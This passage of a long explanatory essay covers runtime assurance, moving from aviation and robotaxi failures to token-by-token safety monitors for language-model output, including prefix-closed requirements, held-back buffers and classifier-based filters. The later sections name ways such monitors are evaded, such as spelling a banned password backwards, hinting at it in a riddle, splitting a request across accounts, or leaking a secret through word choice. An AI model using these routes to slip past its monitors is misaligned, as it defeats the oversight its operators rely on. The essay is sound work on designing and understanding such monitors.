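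The captain countered each activation and kept the stabiliser above about 5 units on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used the trim switches too briefly, and the setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under a minute. Even a pull of 103 pounds on the column could not hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

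The crew had little chance of working out what was wrong. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software gave the warning only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about 80% of airlines, had not bought. The false reading set off several other warnings, so the first officer was searching for and reading out a checklist about unreliable airspeed while a controller gave the flight eight heading changes.

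AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed official US guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. Boeing therefore relied on the crew as the backup for MCAS without telling them it existed. KNKT judged both the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, also after a false angle-of-attack reading. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that 157 people died in the Ethiopian crash.

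Boeing then changed MCAS in three ways. It now activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. The pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Comparing the sensors would have prevented the Lion Air activations, since the two readings were 21° apart. It would not help if both sensors were wrong by about the same amount, as on the A321, whose two frozen sensors differed by less than half a degree. The crew's safety would then depend on the other two changes, which limit what MCAS can do.

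### A backup with the same bug

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which work out the rocket's attitude and motion. One was active while the other ran on standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby. Both units had the same hardware and software, so this was ordinary redundancy rather than Simplex, in which the backup is simpler than the system it replaces.

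On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced both shutdowns to the same calculation. Each unit was converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, which caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any error.

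The main computer had no working unit to switch to. As the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, broke up and destroyed itself.

The calculation was part of a routine that aligns the unit before launch, and it had no use in flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The number stayed small on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine, but the engineers kept it because they preferred not to change software that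 worked.

The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. There is no sign that anyone checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The simulations of the complete flight also missed the error, because they used a software model in place of the real units.

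A duplicate protects well against a broken part, since two parts rarely break at the same moment. But two copies of a program given the same input fail in the same way, so duplication doesn't protect against a design error. Sha's reliability figures for a program with a backup don't apply to two identical copies, which are no more reliable than one if every failure comes from a design error.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown of both inertial reference units on a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. The units were in working order and could have kept sending their best estimates. The Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

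In its statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) accepted all of the recommendations. Engineers would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down after an error, and test real units on simulated trajectories. Any one of these measures would probably have saved the first flight, but none of them gives the standby unit different software, so another design error could still affect both units at once. Eight months after the statement, ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) reported changes to the rocket's electrical systems and software.

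The agency noted that the inquiry had not faulted the system's architecture. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disagreed with the inquiry's emphasis on software and argued that the real faults were in the requirements and the design of the whole system. The evidence supports him on at least one point, because the supplier was following its specification when it designed the units to shut down.

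### A crew that was not ready

On an airliner in cruise, the autopilot normally flies and the pilots are the fallback. This reverses the arrangement on the F-16, where an automatic manoeuvre backs up the pilot. The airliner arrangement also differs from Simplex, because engineers can't verify a crew the way they can verify a short program.

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected inconsistent speeds, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls changed to alternate law, a mode without protection against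 a high angle of attack.

The computers on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights kept acting on false data, but here they stopped doing so while the aircraft was in level cruise, from which a prepared crew could easily have continued. The original loss of speed readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11° within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The co-pilot increased thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40°. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes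 after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The design of the stall warning probably misled the pilots. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the co-pilot briefly pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

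Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. BEA also criticised the safety model behind such procedures, which assumes that a surprised crew will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. This crew lost control of the flight path, which made the fault harder to understand, and because they didn't understand it, they never used the right procedure.

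Five years later, the Lufthansa crew flew in alternate law without trouble. They had entered it deliberately from level flight, after almost an hour of discussion, and had most of another hour to get used to it before landing. The Air France crew entered it without warning, in turbulence, while their instruments showed false airspeeds and a series of fault messages.

Airlines and regulators already knew that the probes could ice up. Air France had begun to fit a different model, and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. EASA had studied earlier cases and decided not to make the change compulsory. After the accident, BEA made 41 recommendations, including regular practice in high-altitude stalls, simulator training with an element of surprise, a clear alert when speed readings disagree, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. Better probes make sudden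 handovers rarer, and better displays and training help crews cope with them. But as handovers become rarer, pilots get less experience of them in real flight, so their readiness depends almost entirely on training.

Each case broke a different assumption:

| Assumption | Case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The data check removes false readings | Qantas 72 | Two sudden pitch-downs; at least 119 people injured |
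| Sensors do not fail together in the same way | Lufthansa 1829 | A drop of about 4,000 feet; the computers rejected the one working sensor |
| Pilots will quickly recognise and stop a faulty override | 737 MAX | Two crashes; 346 people killed |
| The backup does not share the fault | Ariane 501 | Both units shut down within about 0.05 seconds; rocket destroyed |
| The fallback is ready to take control | Air France 447 | An unrecognised stall; 228 people killed |

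## How has runtime assurance failed in driverless cars and robots?

Unlike an aircraft, which has to keep flying, a driverless car can stop when its software meets a fault or a situation it can't handle. Its fallback is to stop where it is or to pull over first. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*, a term defined in SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the standard requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't the smallest possible.

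In Simplex terms, designers treat standing still as the safe set. That was right for the car and the wall, where nothing else was moving. On a real street, a stationary car can be hit by another driver or hold up an ambulance. Pulling over avoids some of these problems, but it requires the car to move. Stopping is also the obvious fallback for a language model, which can end its answer.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

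On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

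| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the way; the car plans to steer round it |
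| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's way; emergency |

Every time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. At first, the car had plenty of room to stop. It was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a rough calculation from the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet.

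Once the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before braking. Uber called this delay *action suppression* and had added it out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

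The F-16's designers also worried about false alarms, but they set their delay to leave the fallback enough time to work, whereas Uber's delay started when the car was already too close to stop.

The delay alone doesn't explain the death, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By the same rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately under that limit would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

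Uber was relying on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet it rarely checked the videos recorded inside its cars. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, which removed another possible fallback.

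Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed in December 2018, each car had two people on board and a top speed of 25 mph, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The software now stored an object's earlier positions, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and braked immediately even if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. In its simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent other crashes, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

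### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started to pull over. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because her body made one of the wheels slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

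The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). Because of these errors, the car kept moving instead of making an emergency stop. The software had a suitable fallback in the emergency stop, but it chose to pull over. Pulling over clears the lane after a minor scrape, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

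Cruise's designers had not prepared for this situation. In internal discussions, staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

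Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it. Critics had previously attacked Cruise because its robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this may have led the company to favour moving quickly, but he offers no direct evidence of that motive.

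Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event, and the company initially kept its fleet running. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its first report to the federal safety regulator had left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report as part of an agreement with the Department of Justice to defer prosecution. The company also published an outside investigation it had commissioned, and said that understanding where it fell short would help it improve its technology.

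### Hundreds of cars asking for help

Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes have a remote worker confirm that it is safe to go (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for guidance than normal, and cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

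In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some accounts mistake this for the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so most of the cars were in working order. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

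KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. This can be enough if cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each car needs an operator 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars would need help at once, and the number would practically never exceed 70. But if a power cut leaves 300 cars needing help at once, 230 have to wait on the road.

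The phone line for emergency services was overloaded too, and a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A recovery region calculated for one car doesn't cover this kind of failure. A car waiting at a dark junction may be within all its own limits, since it has hit nothing and hasn't crossed without permission. But a city also needs its streets clear enough for ambulances, and checking each car separately can't show that they are. The cars also got in one another's way. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that freeing one robotaxi might require moving another first. That is difficult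 if the company's software and remote staff treat every car as independent.

In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address in that proceeding. It apologised at a city hearing in March. By then it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave the city no figures. Since July 2026, state law has required operators of driverless cars to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

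The blackout fix covers only one reason many cars might stop at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic on 4 July 2026 after running out of charge.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Many driverless cars also stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026). A police officer quoted by The Express Tribune said that at least 100 had stopped. Many were in the middle of the road, some on fast main roads.

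The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. One told reporters he spent nearly two hours in his car, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) quotes another passenger, who said the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button. He said he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police said nobody was injured, although there were some minor collisions.

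Police gave the preliminary cause as a system failure. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the minimal risk fallback and made the cars stop where they were. It also says that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. Baidu has not confirmed the lost connection, though customer service told one passenger that there was a network fault. If the commentary is right, the lost connection stopped the cars together, and passengers then overwhelmed the support lines.

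Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. The service resumed in three outlying districts in early August. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not published the cause or its fixes. China also stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026).

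A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require a car to rely on its onboard software when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. This would make a mass stoppage less likely, but it leaves more decisions to the kind of software that misjudged the Cruise collision. Koopman instead advises waiting for remote staff after a collision, but that works only if the car has a connection and someone is free to answer. If a car hit a pedestrian during a network failure, Koopman's rule about locating everyone first would require it to stay where it was, even if it was blocking an ambulance, unless its own sensors could establish that nobody was underneath.

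## What changes when the state is a partial text?

Stopping often failed as a fallback on the road because everything around the car kept moving. When a language model stops writing, the unfinished answer doesn't change. This makes text easier to keep safe than a car for one class of requirements. A monitor that checks every token can enforce those requirements completely just by ending the answer. But much of what people mean by harmful text falls outside that class.

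### Text as the thing under control

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare a language model to a vehicle and its text to the path the vehicle takes. They write each step as

*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) ⊕ *t*(*k*)

where *x* is the text so far, *t* is the chosen token and ⊕ means "add to the end". Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning use the same description, among them Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*. In their version, the prefix also includes the operator's instructions to the model.

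| Control term | Car and wall | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The prefix |
| Command | Acceleration or braking | The next token |
| Next state | Predicted from the equations of motion | The prefix with the token added |
| Constraint set | The car has not hit the wall | The answer meets the requirement |
| Simplest fallback | Full braking | End the answer |

Adding a token to a text produces an exactly known next state, with no disturbance like wind or ice. The simulated F-16s, by contrast, were only as safe as their flight model was accurate. Sampling does make the text unpredictable, but only through the primary controller's choice of token, and a generator-independent guarantee assumes nothing about that choice.

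The state is also fully observed. The service's software holds the complete list of tokens, so there is no sensor that could freeze, as two did on the Lufthansa flight.

Finally, text has no momentum, so an answer that meets its requirement now will still meet it if the model writes nothing more. The car, by contrast, could be within its limits but already going too fast to avoid the wall. The monitor can also check between any two tokens, so it doesn't need the safety margin that Slagel and colleagues had to add for the time between checks.

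Unlike a car, which can reverse when it gets too close to a wall, a service can't take back a token it has shown. It therefore has to run the check before it releases the token.

There are also far too many states to map in advance, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) describes a related problem inside the model, where the stored record of the text grows with every token and makes the exact state impractical for safety analysis. So a monitor needs a short summary of the text that keeps enough information to check the requirement.

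The monitor doesn't control the whole prefix either. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A user's prompt belongs to the second group. If the requirement is that a certain phrase never appears in the conversation, the user can break it by typing the phrase. An enforceable requirement therefore has to restrict the model's answer, although the restriction may depend on the prompt.

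### A guarantee for prefix-closed requirements

A requirement is *prefix-closed* if, whenever a text meets it, every beginning of that text meets it too. "Never contains this phrase" and "has at most 500 tokens" are both prefix-closed. "Ends with a full stop" is not, because most beginnings of such a text don't end with one.

Suppose that an empty answer meets the requirement and that a program can check any answer against it without error. The monitor then repeats four steps:

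1. Add the model's proposed token to the answer so far.
2. Check whether the longer answer meets the requirement.
3. If it does, release the token.
4. If it doesn't, discard the token and end the answer.

The proof is by induction. The empty answer is acceptable, and the monitor releases a token only after checking that the text with that token added is also acceptable. If the monitor ends the answer, the last acceptable text stays as it is. The reader therefore never sees an unacceptable answer, even halfway through. The proof assumes nothing about the generator, so the guarantee holds even for a model that an attacker controls.

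In Simplex terms, the recovery region equals the constraint set, because an acceptable answer stays acceptable when generation stops. Engineers had to derive the inequality *v*² ≤ 2*d* to define the car's recovery region, but here the requirement itself defines it.

Prefix-closure ensures that the monitor never interrupts an answer that would have met the requirement once complete, but the safety proof doesn't use it. If a complete answer meets a prefix-closed requirement, so does every beginning of it, and every check passes. Without closure, the monitor may stop a good answer because one of its beginnings fails the check. In the worst case, it stops every answer at the first token, which keeps the system safe but makes it useless.

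Closure also lets a service run fewer checks. It can hold back 20 tokens and check the answer once with all 20 included. If the answer passes, it would also pass if it were cut off at any earlier point.

### A banned phrase, token by token

Suppose a service must never reveal the password "blue heron", so its answer must not contain this phrase. The monitor can check this exactly, without rereading the answer, by tracking the longest ending of the text so far that matches a beginning of the phrase. The phrase has ten characters, so the monitor needs only eleven states, for zero to ten matching characters. It should compare characters rather than tokens, because a model can split the same phrase into tokens in several ways.

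The table shows what happens when the model tries to write "The password is blue heron". The monitor in the last column can also keep a buffer of tokens it holds back from the reader. It buffers any ending that might turn into the phrase, and drops that ending if it does.

| Proposed token | Matching ending | Reader sees, if the monitor can only stop | Reader sees, if the monitor can also hold text back |
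|---|---|---|---|
| The | None | The | The |
| password | None | The password | The password |
| is | None | The password is | The password is |
| blue | blue | The password is blue | The password is |
| her | blue her | The password is blue her | The password is |
| on | blue heron | The password is blue her | The password is |

Both monitors enforce the requirement perfectly, but the first releases nearly the whole password. The requirement is at fault because it bans only the complete phrase, while its author wanted to protect the secret. The second monitor protects the password better and never holds back more than nine characters. If the model had written "blue sky", that monitor would have released "blue" as soon as the next letter ruled out the password. Neither monitor would catch the password if the model spelled it backwards or hinted at it with a riddle about a wading bird.

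Instead of stopping, the monitor could make the model choose another token. Miyaoka and Inoue do this with the discrete version of a control barrier function. They give each text a score *h*, which is negative when the text is undesirable, and allow a token only if

*h*(*x* ⊕ *t*) ≥ γ*h*(*x*)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 allows the score to fall only slightly at each step, while 0 allows any token that keeps the text acceptable. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

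Suppose that after "The password is blue her", the model gives 70% to "on", 20% to "d" and 10% to "b". With the phrase ban, the filter removes "on", leaving "d" with 67% and "b" with 33%. The answer becomes "blue herd" or "blue herb". Either answer meets the requirement but is false, and an attentive reader could still guess the password.

### What a monitor can enforce

Long before chat services existed, computer security researchers had worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce on a program. Their work builds on a distinction that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made precise in 1985. A *safety property*, such as "the answer never contains the phrase", states that nothing bad ever happens. If a run of the program breaks it, some finite beginning of that run has already broken it, and no continuation can repair it. A *liveness property*, such as "the answer eventually cites a source",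 can still be met after any finite beginning of a run.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program and can only halt it. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a requirement only if three conditions hold:

- The requirement judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a beginning of a run breaks the requirement, no continuation can repair it.
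- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The second condition, prefix-closure, is necessary because if the monitor allowed a bad beginning, the program might stop before repairing it. The third condition always holds for an answer with a maximum length. For a single answer, then, the safety properties are exactly the prefix-closed requirements.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor can't stop everything that could violate them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing. For the same reason, a text monitor can enforce a limit of 500 tokens but can't ensure that an answer arrives within ten seconds.

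Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker defined the boundary exactly in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They said a monitor must be *sound*, so that its output always meets the requirement, and *transparent*, so that it leaves acceptable runs unchanged. A monitor that can only halt achieves both for exactly those safety properties that a program can check on any finite run and that an empty run satisfies. The empty-run condition excludes requirements that no run can meet, which a monitor would break even by halting at once.

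They also studied *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a doubtful sequence of actions and release it once it becomes acceptable. If every run is finite, edit automata can enforce any requirement that they can check and that an empty run satisfies, whether or not the requirement is prefix-closed. The second monitor in the password example works this way.

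The method depends on keeping the held actions hidden. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't pretend to send the email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Displaying a token is like sending the email. What a service can enforce therefore depends on how much text it holds back. If it streams each token as soon as the token passes the check, it can enforce only prefix-closed requirements. If it holds back whole answers, it can enforce any requirement that has an exact test, but its users have to wait.

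*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to language models that send emails or move money. The monitor has to decide on each action before it takes effect and can't hold it for later. It can enforce a safety property exactly when at least one sequence of actions satisfies the property and the monitor can recognise every acceptable beginning of such a sequence. Letting the monitor substitute another action can make the system more useful, but it doesn't increase the range of properties the monitor can enforce. Likewise, replacing a token may save an answer that would otherwise be cut off, but it doesn't make any new kind of requirement enforceable.

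### When half an answer is worse than none

Some requirements are met only once the text is complete. Suppose an answer says "Take two tablets every four hours, but never more than eight in a day." A reader who sees only the first half and follows it day and night takes twelve tablets a day. The requirement that every dose comes with its daily limit is not prefix-closed, because the full sentence meets it and the first half doesn't.

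Schneider describes the same difficulty in online trade. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except delivering the service a customer has paid for, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. If a text monitor checks every token against the dose requirement, it has to block any answer that gives the dose before the limit. If it lets the dose through and then stops the text for some other reason, the reader is left with a dose and no limit, which is dangerous.

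In this example, the operator can require the limit to come before the dose. This requirement is prefix-closed, so any beginning of an answer that meets it is safe to leave on the screen. Alternatively, the monitor can withhold the dose until the model writes the limit, so the reader never sees the dose without the limit. Both approaches need a program that reliably recognises doses and limits.

### The reader is not in the prefix

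The prefix is the complete state of the text, but the harm people want to prevent happens after somebody reads it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define the state as the true state of the world, which can include a person's bank balance or how much risk that person is willing to take. The language model never observes this state perfectly. It receives only a description, such as the code of a web page. They define failure "in *outcome space*, not text-token space". A shopping assistant fails, for example, if the user's balance falls below the monthly cost of living.

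A partial text can omit facts that determine whether an answer is safe, which undermines the claim that text is fully observed. Suppose two people ask which antibiotic doctors commonly prescribe for an ear infection, and the model begins to write "amoxicillin". One has a severe penicillin allergy, which makes the drug dangerous, but hasn't mentioned it. The two prefixes are identical, so any monitor that reads only the prefix has to give both the same verdict, and it either lets a dangerous answer through or blocks a harmless one. A better classifier can't solve this, because the missing fact isn't in its input. A service can ask the user or look at a medical record, which adds the fact to the state, but it can't do this for every fact that might matter.

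Facts that change over time cause the same problem. The sentence "The mountain road is open" may be correct on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday. To catch such errors, a monitor needs a reliable source of information about the road, which brings back the sensor faults that text seemed to avoid.

One response is to be cautious about everything the monitor can't see. Pandya and colleagues note that a strict version of their method would require every state of the world that fits an observation to be safe. For text, this would block any answer that could hurt some possible reader, including much ordinary medical advice. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) works out when a bound can hold for every generator even when the monitor sees only part of the state.

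A system that includes the reader also has momentum, because the reader's situation keeps developing after the model stops writing. Someone halfway through an emergency repair, for example, has already turned off one valve and needs to know about the next. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act is not always safe, such as when a model declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle. An unfinished set of instructions can leave a reader in a similar position.

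Harm can also come from several conversations combined. Someone might ask for one stage of a dangerous procedure today and the next stage tomorrow from another account, and each answer might be harmless by itself. If the service knew that both accounts belonged to the same person, it could treat all of that person's conversations as one long text, and the theory would apply again. But it usually can't be sure who is behind each account, and different people can also pool the answers they get.

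Leaks of secret information are harder still, because they can break the first of Schneider's conditions. Suppose the operator's instructions contain a patient's test result, and the model opens with "Hello" if the result is positive and "Hi" if it is negative. Checking one answer can't show that "Hello" gives away the result, because the leak lies in the difference between that answer and the one the model would have given with the other result. Schneider points out that a monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. In this example, the strictest rule would be to keep the test result out of the model's instructions.

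### "Harmful" has no exact test

The proof also assumes an exact check. A program can count tokens or find a phrase without error, but no program detects harm without error. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can check exactly whether transfers stay below a daily cap, or whether the assistant sends anything after the user has withdrawn permission. But whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, so the system has to rely on a judge that can be wrong. Ray also cites Glukhov and colleagues (2023), who showed that censoring text by its meaning is undecidable, so no program can get every case right. A classifier could still be right almost all the time, but that is weaker than what the proof assumes.

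People can try to replace a vague requirement with a precise one, as the phrase ban did for the password. Schneider warned that this step is easy to get wrong. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. Language offers far more ways to convey the same thing. Automatic translation into formal rules has also been unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning on one benchmark. Newer models may translate better. The paper also rates the evidence for most of the field's main findings as very weak.

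The usual alternative is to define the constraint set with a trained classifier. To produce cheerful text, Miyaoka and Inoue set *h* to a classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". They acknowledge that a perfect test of desirable text is hard to build. The filter also depends on the classifier's scores at every token, but the classifier was trained on whole texts, so it may classify "It is a nice day." correctly and still misclassify "It is a".

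In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train classifiers on a model's internal activity as it writes. Each training example comes from a partial answer but takes its label from the complete one, so every position in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Here is some information". They state that their guarantee depends on the learned boundary matching the intended one.

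*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor has only an approximate signal during generation of whether the current output is safe. The induction therefore proves that every released text passed the classifier, but it proves that the text was harmless only if the classifier never misses harm.

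## What could serve as the simple, trusted fallback for text?

The proof for prefix-closed requirements used the simplest possible fallback, ending the answer. When its monitor raises an alarm, a service can also send a refusal or a prewritten text, force the model into a fixed format, delete the latest tokens and let the model try again, or hand the conversation to another language model, as some chat services already do.

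| Fallback | What someone can verify | What it depends on | How useful it is | When it is itself unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the reply | Everything, since it adds no text | The text already on the screen | As useful as the unfinished answer | Half the answer is worse than none |
| Fixed refusal | Every word, by reading it | Only the software that sends it | Low | The user needs help urgently |
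| Reviewed template or passage | Every word, by reading it | Choosing the right text and keeping it current | High if it fits the question | The text is wrong for this user or out of date |
| Output limited to a grammar | The form of the output | The model's choice of content | High for forms and data | The content is well formed but false |
| Delete and regenerate | Results on a sample of tests | Usually the same model; text the reader hasn't seen | Often a full answer | The new text repeats the fault |
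| Smaller or older model | Results on a sample of tests | Its training and the prefix it receives | A full but often weaker answer | It fails on the same input |

### Texts that someone can read in advance

A fixed refusal such as "I can't help with that" is the closest text equivalent to bubble sort as a simple, trusted fallback. A reviewer only has to read it once, because the software sends the same words whatever the user types, and no attack on the language model can change them.

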